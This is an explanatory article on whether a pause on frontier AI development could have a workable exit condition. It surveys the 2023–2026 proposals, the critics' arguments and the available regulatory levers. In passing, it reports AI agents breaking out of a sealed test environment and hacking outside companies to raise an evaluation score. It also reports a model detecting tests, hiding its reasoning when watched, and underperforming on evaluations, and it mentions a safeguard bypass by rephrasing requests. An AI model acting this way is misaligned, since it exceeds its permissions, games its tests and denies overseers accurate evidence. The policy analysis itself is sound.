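# Arguments against a pause on frontier AI development, and whether a pause could have a workable end

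## What would a pause on frontier AI stop, and who has called for one?

A pause on frontier AI is a proposed temporary halt to some defined part of developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI* means whichever models lead the field at a given time, plus the training of their successors. Public calls for a halt increased sharply in March 2023 with an open letter, and by the end of 2026 they came from members of the US Congress, prominent scientists and some employees of the AI companies. Much of the argument concerns whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping. Critics also argue that, even if it is, a halt has no end and a regulator has nothing definite to regulate if nobody can say what would make it safe to start again. The strength of that objection depends first on what a proposal would stop, and the proposals differ a great deal.

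### How developers make a frontier model, and where a halt would fall

The work has four main stages, which overlap in practice. In *pre-training*, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents. At each step, the training program compares the network's prediction with the actual next fragment, then adjusts the network's weights, the huge set of numbers that make it up, so that the correct fragment becomes more likely. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), this is the slowest and most expensive stage.

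The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The network attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a mathematical problem, a scoring system grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models gain much of their skill as *agents*, systems that carry out many steps on their own with real software, during this stage. Developers can repeat this stage many times on the same pre-trained network, so capabilities can keep rising without a new pre-training run.

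Company staff and outside evaluators then *test* the model to check what it can do, whether it follows instructions, and whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. *Release* is the last stage. Most leading companies sell access and keep the weights on their own machines, but some publish the weights for anyone to download, and a later pause can't recall those copies. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, a launch that Phillips (2026) describes in *Call Me A Radical*.

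A company can also use a new model for its own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Many of the 2026 calls for a pause focus on this internal use because it could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors.

The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter from a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. It asked AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's best model. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", though OpenAI never published GPT-4's size. Developers have since built smaller models that outperform GPT-4, so a limit on size would have allowed many models that a limit on power would have stopped.

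Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a wider stop. Their 2026 bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. It would also permanently prohibit developing or deploying *superintelligence*, roughly AI that surpasses human abilities across the board. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A separate bill, described in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), would restrict an input to all four stages by prohibiting the construction of new AI data centres.

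Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has chosen much narrower pauses. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that his company delayed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January, and that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

Which accidents a pause could prevent depends on the stage of development it covers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This happened during testing, so a rule that covered only release would not have prevented it, and neither would a ban on new pre-training runs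 once the model existed.

Under most of these proposals, people could keep using the AI products they already have. The Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that its proposed pause implied no ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. This is less certain under the Sanders–Casar bill because of how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition, under which the system must exceed people across most domains.

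The difference between "match" and "exceed" could determine what happens to products already on sale. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders first announced his legislation, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On a strict reading, the broader definition might cover such a model, and the new agency's duties would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence.

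### Pause, moratorium, conditional pause, pacing

Advocates of a *pause* intend it to be temporary, so it needs an end date or an *exit condition*, which is an event or finding that permits development to resume, in part or in full. An *open-ended moratorium* is a halt with neither. Hardly anyone in this debate has explicitly asked for one. The closest request is a fallback in the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" of unspecified length if the labs did not pause quickly. Critics who attack open-ended moratoria are therefore mostly predicting what a pause with a vague or unreachable exit condition would become.

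A *conditional pause* begins only when a stated danger sign, the *trigger*, appears. Several large developers have promised one. In its release on the bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards. It also cites later promises from Meta and OpenAI to halt development in similar circumstances. The office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That seems too strong a claim about OpenAI, which had already interrupted its model training after the July break-in.

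*Pacing* means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to safeguard their models and to *align* them, which means making them reliably do what people intend. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had taken enough time.

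The difference between pacing AI development and pausing it is smaller than the terms suggest. By November, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, which would pause one activity for a fixed time. He also wanted the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily on safety grounds, which is in effect a conditional pause.

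### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March 2023, lists 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months and set no maximum. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor. The major labs kept training. In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk publish, held a debate week on the idea. Most contributors took the danger seriously but disagreed about a pause, partly over whether a temporary one would become lasting.

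Looking back on this first round, Amodei argues that a slowdown "made little sense back then". In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about how stronger systems might go wrong. Nobody could therefore say what they would do with the extra time.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, one sentence long. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has no addressee and sets no date. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, insists that it calls for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.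 That is right about the ambition, but the statement does include two conditions for lifting the prohibition. It is also narrower in one respect than the 2023 letter, which would have stopped the next generation of models, because it covers only superintelligence and sets no limit on less capable systems.

The next calls started inside the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of the company's own development work Claude was doing. Anthropic wanted a slowdown to be possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down at that time.

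The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. More than 1,200 people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). The signatories asked for the means to slow down in case it became necessary, so they proposed no duration. OpenAI endorsed the idea in equally conditional terms, in a statement that referred to a need to pace "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

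Firmer demands followed in the autumn. Sanders announced his legislation on 3 September, and he and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September with endorsements from current employees of several AI companies. They want Congress to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until the new agency has written its rules. In his first essay on pacing, published the same month, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, asked governments to require the same of its rivals, and wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

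The calls in November came from senior figures at the two leading American developers. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers commit to common limits on capability and stay below them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He specified neither the initial limit nor a start date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman describes this as "a high-level idea" and expects the limits to rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Also on 30 November, Amodei's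 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for US legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other nations to agree on guardrails that keep humans in control of AI. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promises to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. He hopes leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Sanders answered the chief executives on 2 December in a speech on the Senate floor, again demanding a pause and a ban.

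### Who stands where

People who doubt the danger see no reason to give up or delay the benefits. President Donald Trump takes the same position, but argues more from economic growth and the race with China than from any analysis of the risk. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

Others accept the danger but still oppose a pause, mainly because they expect less careful developers or authoritarian governments to continue while others pause. Amodei, for example, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He is also the most prominent advocate of pacing, or slowing development. Its supporters believe that current models are now good enough subjects for safety research that extra months would provide real protection. The two positions are compatible, and in 2026 many people who reject a pause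 propose a slowdown instead.

Those who want a halt think that slowing down would only delay a catastrophe. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you don't just ease up," Sanders says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose, so approving models case by case would let companies continue dangerously with official approval. This is a serious argument against pacing, but it also raises a problem for a pause, because people who cannot tell which models are dangerous will also have difficulty telling when it is safe to resume.

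## Why do critics say a pause has no way to end?

Some critics go further than saying it would be difficult to tell when to resume. They argue that no finding could ever justify resuming, because nobody can say what researchers would have to find. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but their separate complaints fit together like this:

1. The justification for a pause is a danger.
2. Before anyone lifts the pause, someone must show that the danger has passed.
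3. To show that, people need a named hazard, a way to measure it, and an agreed level that they will tolerate.
4. For advanced AI, at least one of these things is missing.
5. So no finding could lift the pause.

When a city closes a beach after a sewage spill, it has everything listed in premise 3. Officials know which bacteria to look for, count them in water samples, and reopen the beach when the count falls below a legal limit. Critics of an AI pause say that nobody has an equivalent count or limit for AI, and some doubt that the danger exists.

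### "A pause toward what, exactly?"

In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, a June 2026 commentary, Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems at the National University of Singapore, asks what a pause would be "toward". He lists what would need to be settled: what alignment research would have to achieve before development could safely resume, how well researchers would have to understand what happens inside a model, which institutions would have to exist first, and who would verify them. Without answers, he writes, a pause is "merely a deferral".

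Hahn was holding Anthropic to its own standard. He was responding to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" but specifies none of these. The report does give the pause a purpose, to let "societal structures and alignment research" catch up with the technology, and Anthropic promises in it to organise discussions and publish the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists what a verifiable pause would need, including agreed thresholds and a body with the standing to call it, and concludes that "None of that exists today".

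Hahn is a little unfair to Anthropic when he describes the report as a call for a worldwide pause, because the company asked only for the world to have the option of one. It's reasonable to want the ability to pause before deciding when a pause should end. Still, anyone who builds that option will have to answer Hahn's questions before using it.

The five premises also omit the adjudicator that Anthropic requires. Even if everyone agreed on the hazard, the measurement and the limit, a company that wants to resume and a government that doesn't could read the same test result differently, so somebody needs the authority to decide. Policymakers, analysts and regulators already use AI to do research and reason through technical questions, and Hahn thinks this may be weakening the judgement an adjudicator would need. A pause that left today's models in use wouldn't stop that. Hahn offers no evidence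 of how large the effect is, but it is a reason not to assume that adjudicators would get better during a pause.

### Does a pause depend on a danger that must pass?

Premise 1 is mostly right. Even people who want a pause for the sake of institutions or research want it because they expect trouble without them. But people need not measure the danger that justifies a pause in order to end it. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research together while the industry builds what Semafor calls "scaffolding around safe development". People can often check whether a piece of work is finished without knowing how much danger remains. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to develop it safely and the ability to evaluate its risks.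 A pause uses the first to buy time to improve the other two. This begins to answer Hahn's question, but it leaves open how much improvement is enough.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy scholars, disputes premise 1. Three days after Anthropic's report, it repeated its view that recursive self-improvement in software won't produce an autonomous, all-powerful system (Internet Governance Project, 2026). If that is right, there is no reason to pause, so the question of how to end a pause doesn't arise. The group points out that humanity has survived the three years since the first pause letter and that American unemployment was only 4.3%. This is weak evidence, because recursive self-improvement hadn't started in those years.

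The doubters have better evidence in Anthropic's own data. The company took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, judging the results, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The gap between Claude and people seems to be closing, but Anthropic concedes that Claude is still well behind in choosing goals, which a system would have to do well to design its own successor.

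Critics who argue that self-improvement will level off can't easily also claim that no finding could lift a pause. They are making a prediction about a definite process, and evidence that it had levelled off could end a pause. Anthropic describes a future in which progress flattens for lack of a new idea or enough chips and electricity, although the company thinks this unlikely. But researchers might have to keep building stronger models to find out whether self-improvement levels off, and a pause would forbid that.

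Premise 2 is easier to refute, because a pause can end without anyone showing anything about the danger. It could end on a set date. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two Berkeley professors describe a "hardwired" pause of perhaps ten years, which manufacturers would bring about by making chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. A pause could also end on a definite condition, such as failed diplomacy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

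With such exits, the danger may be as great when work resumes as when it stopped. Hahn's objection that a pause only defers the problem applies fully to a pause that ends on a set date, unless researchers have used the time well. So critics can keep a narrower version of premise 2, which is that a pause can end without a safety finding, but its ending is then no evidence that it worked.

### Unknown hazard, unknown probability, unsettled tolerance

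The standard example of a danger that scientists settled by calculation comes from 1942, when physicists working on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others found that the reactions couldn't release energy as fast as the atmosphere could dissipate it. The first bomb test went ahead in 1945.

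The physicists had a named hazard and two quantities to compare, but they hardly needed an agreed tolerance because, by their calculation, the hazard couldn't occur. Premise 3 is therefore slightly too strong, because if researchers can rule a hazard out, nobody has to decide how much of it to accept. But few of the feared outcomes of AI seem likely to be ruled out this way, so in practice critics are right to ask for all three requirements. Whether premise 4 is true depends on which requirement is missing, and so does the remedy.

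**The hazard may be unknown**, but several AI dangers have been identified. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers nuclear war, engineered diseases and runaway AI. It cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that AI couldn't at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because of the safeguards in command systems. A regulator can check for the two developments that RAND said could change this: militaries putting AI models into the decision chain, and models gaining unauthorised access.

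Runaway AI is much vaguer. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation in September set off much of that month's alarm, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Elmore, of the campaign group PauseAI, says it is hard to specify which capabilities would signal disaster: "If we knew that, we'd kind of have the problem solved already". Her concession is probably the best evidence for premise 4, since she wants a "global indefinite pause".

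The remedy for an unknown hazard is to work out the pathways, or steps, by which software could cause the harm, and some of this work has begun. In Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, a Bulgarian version of an American news report, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines an AI that deceives a laboratory worker into making and releasing a lethal virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that automating such work would be like building Lego without instructions. Other people can examine the laboratory steps they disagree about, and perhaps block them.

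Some critics think this exercise will mostly turn up familiar dangers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* predicts that new risks will usually resemble old ones, and the essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* treats AI as an amplifier of existing systemic risks, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. If so, premise 4 is much weaker, because those hazards can already be named. But the case for a general pause would also be weaker, since governments could defend against pandemics and cyberattacks directly.

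**The probability may be unknown.** People can agree on what might happen without knowing how likely it is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls extinction the most likely outcome. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher, says in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that it is not a credible risk. These are all judgements, because there is no record of past cases to calculate a probability from. If a pause were set to end when the probability fell below 1%, people would disagree about when that had happened.

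More evidence is the remedy here. An article in Homeland Security Newswire argues that analysts should examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately, because the severity of an outcome is a poor guide to its probability. But the evidence may be hard to get. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that one of Anthropic's models was already at the upper end of what METR's tests could measure. Even a perfect test of that kind would measure only what a model can do, not how likely it is to do harm. Anthropic also admits that the tools needed to understand "which trendline we are actually on" may prove impossible to build.

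**The acceptable level of risk may be unsettled.** HeadTopics' *AI開発一時停止への懐疑論*, published in Japanese in November 2026, reports a safety engineer's complaint that "safe enough" has no number attached. The engineer argues that a safety assessment must eventually estimate how many people might die, and that the debate about a pause lacks the data to do this. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, names nobody and seems to combine several speakers, so it is poor evidence of what any one engineer thinks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint under her own name. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which reports on interviews WIRED published that month, she says people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment.

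The complaint about "safe enough" conflates two questions. The first is how many people a system might kill, which better evidence would help to answer. The second is how many deaths are acceptable, which depends on what people want, so more laboratory work won't answer it. Two people could agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and still disagree completely about whether to go ahead. HeadTopics likewise describes safety assessment as resting on the democratic question of how safe a system must be before society accepts it. Elmore says that the heads of AI companies are more willing to take risks than most people, partly because they may expect almost unlimited benefits.

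A vote, a law or a regulator's ruling can settle a risk tolerance, and none of them has to wait for a pause. Elmore would accept such a decision. She would feel much better about going ahead if humanity had first explored the ways to make AI safe and a truly representative worldwide vote then favoured taking the risk. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement similarly demands "strong public buy-in". Settling the tolerance early wouldn't be enough, because a regulator can't apply a legal limit on expected deaths without being able to estimate them.

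### Is an exit impossible, or has nobody written one?

The conclusion that no finding could lift a pause doesn't follow from the premises. Premise 4 covers only what is missing now, so critics would also have to show that nobody can ever fill the gaps, and most don't try. Hahn complains that the exit criteria are "absent". Anthropic lists what a pause would need and writes that "None of this is necessarily impossible in principle", though it worries that there isn't enough time.

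In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) opposes a pause because he thinks the world would resume development from a worse position. But he makes almost the same complaint about pacing that critics make about a pause, which is that no one knows what it means or how to implement it. He concludes that people should develop the mechanisms now, before policymakers adopt bad ones. If missing terms are a reason to start drafting them for pacing, they don't by themselves prove that a pause is unworkable.

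People have at least sketched some terms. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on whether to ban superintelligence, the physicist Max Tegmark argued for a ban on the terms of the institute's 2025 statement. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a summary of the debate, he wants safety standards that name harms, so that no regulator has to define superintelligence. For instance, a developer would have to demonstrate that its system won't teach terrorists to make bioweapons or escape human control in unacceptable ways. This deals with the unknown hazard reasonably well but does much less to set the tolerance, because nobody can demonstrate that a system will *never* do something, and someone else would still have to decide what counts as "unacceptable".

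Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI leaves a similar gap in a 2023 Marketplace interview, *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* Under his proposal, developers would pause only after failing specific tests, so the length of the pause would not be arbitrary. They could release the model once they had shown it to be "sufficiently safe", but he doesn't say how safe that is.

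A stronger form of the critics' argument is that terms for ending a pause can be written but AI will never meet them. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, observes in *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) that companies don't know how to prove even relatively weak systems safe, so they can't expect far more powerful ones to be safe. Elmore accepts that people may discover that superintelligence is "just never going to be safe". In that case a pause would have no end, but it would continue because the danger had continued, and its supporters would say it was working. Critics who object to that outcome are objecting to caution about a real danger, which is much harder to defend than a complaint that the terms are missing.

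Dario Amodei's position has a similar gap. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say there what would change his mind. A promise to stop needs a trigger, just as a pause needs an exit condition, and the same three kinds of ignorance make that trigger hard to specify.

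### Who has to prove what?

Supporters of a pause reply that if nobody knows enough to say when it would be safe to resume, nobody knows enough to call it safe to continue. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a recent case. Outside testers of OpenAI's Astra found that the model could tell it was in a test around half the time, so its good behaviour might have been weak evidence that it was safe. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

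Elmore would like to be able to say how a pause would end, but admits that nobody knows. She thinks companies owe everyone else "a reasonable guarantee of safety", and that campaigners don't have to give them criteria for resuming. In a 2026 lecture published by Berkeley Talks (2026), she argued that the mere possibility of AI crippling civilisation is reason enough to pursue a pause.

Critics answer that whoever makes an extraordinary claim bears the burden of proof. Homeland Security Newswire warns that once extinction is counted as a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, however improbable the extinction. Khlaaf says that scientific claims must be open to refutation, or they resemble religious ones. The engineer in HeadTopics' report says that people who warn about AI are inconsistent because they compare it to nuclear weapons but dismiss the risk-assessment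 methods that the nuclear field developed. Hooker recalls that Altman once thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, a fear that now looks quaint. Her example is a fair warning about false alarms, but people learned that GPT-2 was harmless by releasing it, which would be a terrible way to test a truly dangerous model.

The critics are right that someone who predicts a catastrophe should say how it would happen. Their own examples, however, mostly put the burden of proof on the builders. In 1942 the people developing the bomb calculated, before testing it, whether it would ignite the atmosphere. The people who were worried didn't have to prove that it would. Similarly, in Khlaaf's field, engineers normally have to make the case that a nuclear plant is safe before it can run. In Computer Says Kill's *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf*, she also argues that AI companies'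 safety benchmarks are meaningless at best, and at worst proof that today's models aren't safe. If there is no numerical threshold for "safe enough", that counts against releasing a model at least as much as against a pause.

Critics can still say that the bomb's developers had a definite hypothesis to test. A company can show that its model refuses to help with a particular weapon, but it can't rule out a catastrophe that nobody has described. Putting the whole burden of proof on developers would then let an unknown hazard lead to a permanent ban that nobody had decided on. A fair division would have supporters of a pause name the harms and developers show that their systems stay within an agreed limit for each. Elmore would probably reject this, because the harms that worry her most are those people can't yet name.

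Where the evidence is inconclusive, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulating "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. If she is wrong about restarting, over-regulating is a much worse mistake and her comparison is less one-sided.

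Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who argued against Tegmark in the debate, told Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the public wants instead of getting ahead of it. That would put the burden of proof on those who want government to act first. But Ball also describes the use of AI for bioweapons research as "a real threat model, obviously", so even on his view government has at least one definite danger to react to.

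## Can a regulator act on a risk it cannot specify?

Critics also say that an unspecified danger gives a regulator nothing definite to regulate. But regulators rarely act on a danger directly. A fire inspector who orders a second staircase doesn't know what will start a fire or on which floor. The inspector needs a *regulatory lever*, which is something to measure and change, and a reason to think that changing it will save people in most fires.

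AI policy has at least seven levers. They differ mainly in how much a regulator has to know before using them.

| Lever | What the regulator must already know | What it can measure | How it fails if the risk lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | That danger tends to grow with the computing power used in training | Chips, electricity, arithmetic operations in a training run | A cheaply trained model does the harm, or a model gains abilities after training |
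| Security of weights and test environments | Who might steal a model, and how a model might get out of a test | Results of simulated break-ins, access records, network connections | The harm comes from a paying customer, or from weights the developer published |
| Capability tests before release | Which abilities are dangerous, and how they would show up in a test | Scores on set tasks, success rates of hired attackers | Nobody tests for the ability that matters, so the model passes |
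| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident | Number, type and severity of failures | The first incident is the catastrophe |
| Outside audit | What good practice looks like | Whether a company follows its procedures, and what its records show | The company follows its procedures, but they address the wrong danger |
| Liability | Very little in advance, but a court must later decide who caused the harm | Damage already done | Nobody can trace the harm, or it exceeds what the company can pay |
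| Insurance | Roughly how often things go wrong, and how badly | Claims and premiums | Insurers exclude the risk or guess its price |

### What the levers can and can't do

Controls on computing power and security require the least knowledge of the hazard, so people who want a halt rely on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls on governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI on demand. It lists whether other kinds of control exist as an open research question. Computing power and security can be enough for a halt because regulators don't have to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

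Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. A limit on the computing power used in training doesn't count this, so a model could stay under the limit and still be among the most capable.

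Security rules can work regardless of a model's goal. A requirement to seal off test environments would cover the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, whether their goal was a higher score or something worse. But OpenAI had already intended that environment to be sealed. To find out whether an environment is actually sealed, a regulator would have to attack it or hire someone to do so.

The critics' complaint applies best to capability tests, because testers can look only for abilities that somebody has thought of, and they can miss even those. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models underperformed when tested, and others in which researchers got past a model's safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. In another study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical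 advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Amodei gives the critics some support in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, a very likely result was that minor requirements took up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Such mistakes would be harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy. His account is good evidence because he favours regulation and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

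A regulator that relies on incident reports doesn't need to predict what will go wrong, but it does need companies to report problems when they occur. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it contains mostly what journalists noticed. An outside audit could uncover more, because developers know which safety problems arose during training and how their models did on internal tests, and they often have models in-house more capable than anything the public can use.

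Liability also works without a forecast, because a court looks at harm that has already happened. The difficulty is proving causation, since responsibility may be spread among the model's developer, the company that built a product on it and the person who used it, and the evidence may be in the developer's private files. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company from risking a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the company anyway.

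Insurance is the least promising tool for dealing with an unknown risk. Car insurers can set prices because they have records of many similar accidents. There are no such records for AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that there is no precise model to use instead. Insurers could probably price ordinary failures, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's files, but those prices would be of little use in estimating the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

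So a regulator can act on a risk it cannot specify. The critics' stronger argument is that the tools that work without a named hazard are blunt. A regulator could start a pause tomorrow based on computing power, but measuring chips or electricity would not show that it was safe to resume. Tests and audits might show that, but they work only as well as people understand what they are looking for.

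### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the regulator's predicament as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that are useless or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm that a rule would have prevented. The previous edition of their report, in a passage reprinted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned more sharply that if policymakers wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could make the risk impossible to reduce.

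The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A government that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts drafting will therefore be regulating with evidence that is several years old.

Evidence also does not always improve with time. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder since the previous edition of their report, partly because more models can detect when they are being tested, as OpenAI's Astra later could. A policymaker in 2026 knows more about what AI can do than one in 2024, but may have less reason to trust a reassuring test result.

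A regulator can partly address this problem by starting with rules that produce evidence, such as reporting requirements and audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends this approach. Such rules cost little if the danger turns out to be small, and a government can use the results to design stricter ones if it turns out to be large. But they don't settle what companies may do while the evidence comes in, which is the question supporters of a pause are trying to answer.

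### Does precaution favour a pause?

The best-known rule for acting without proof is the *precautionary principle*, which comes in mild and strong versions. Under the mild version in a 1990 United Nations declaration, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay preventing threatened damage that is serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued at a 1998 meeting, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

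The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no directions at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Applied consistently, it would forbid training the next model, which might escape control, and would also forbid a pause, which might delay a medicine or leave a hospital without a better defence against hackers. Sunstein does accept spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster.

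Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. For example, they tend to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. He is right that "better safe than sorry" can't be the whole case for a pause. Opponents use much the same reasoning when they say that a country can't risk falling behind, and it isn't enough to make their case either.

A narrower principle is less vulnerable to this objection. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers cases in which people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. One response is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the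 odds would sensibly choose B.

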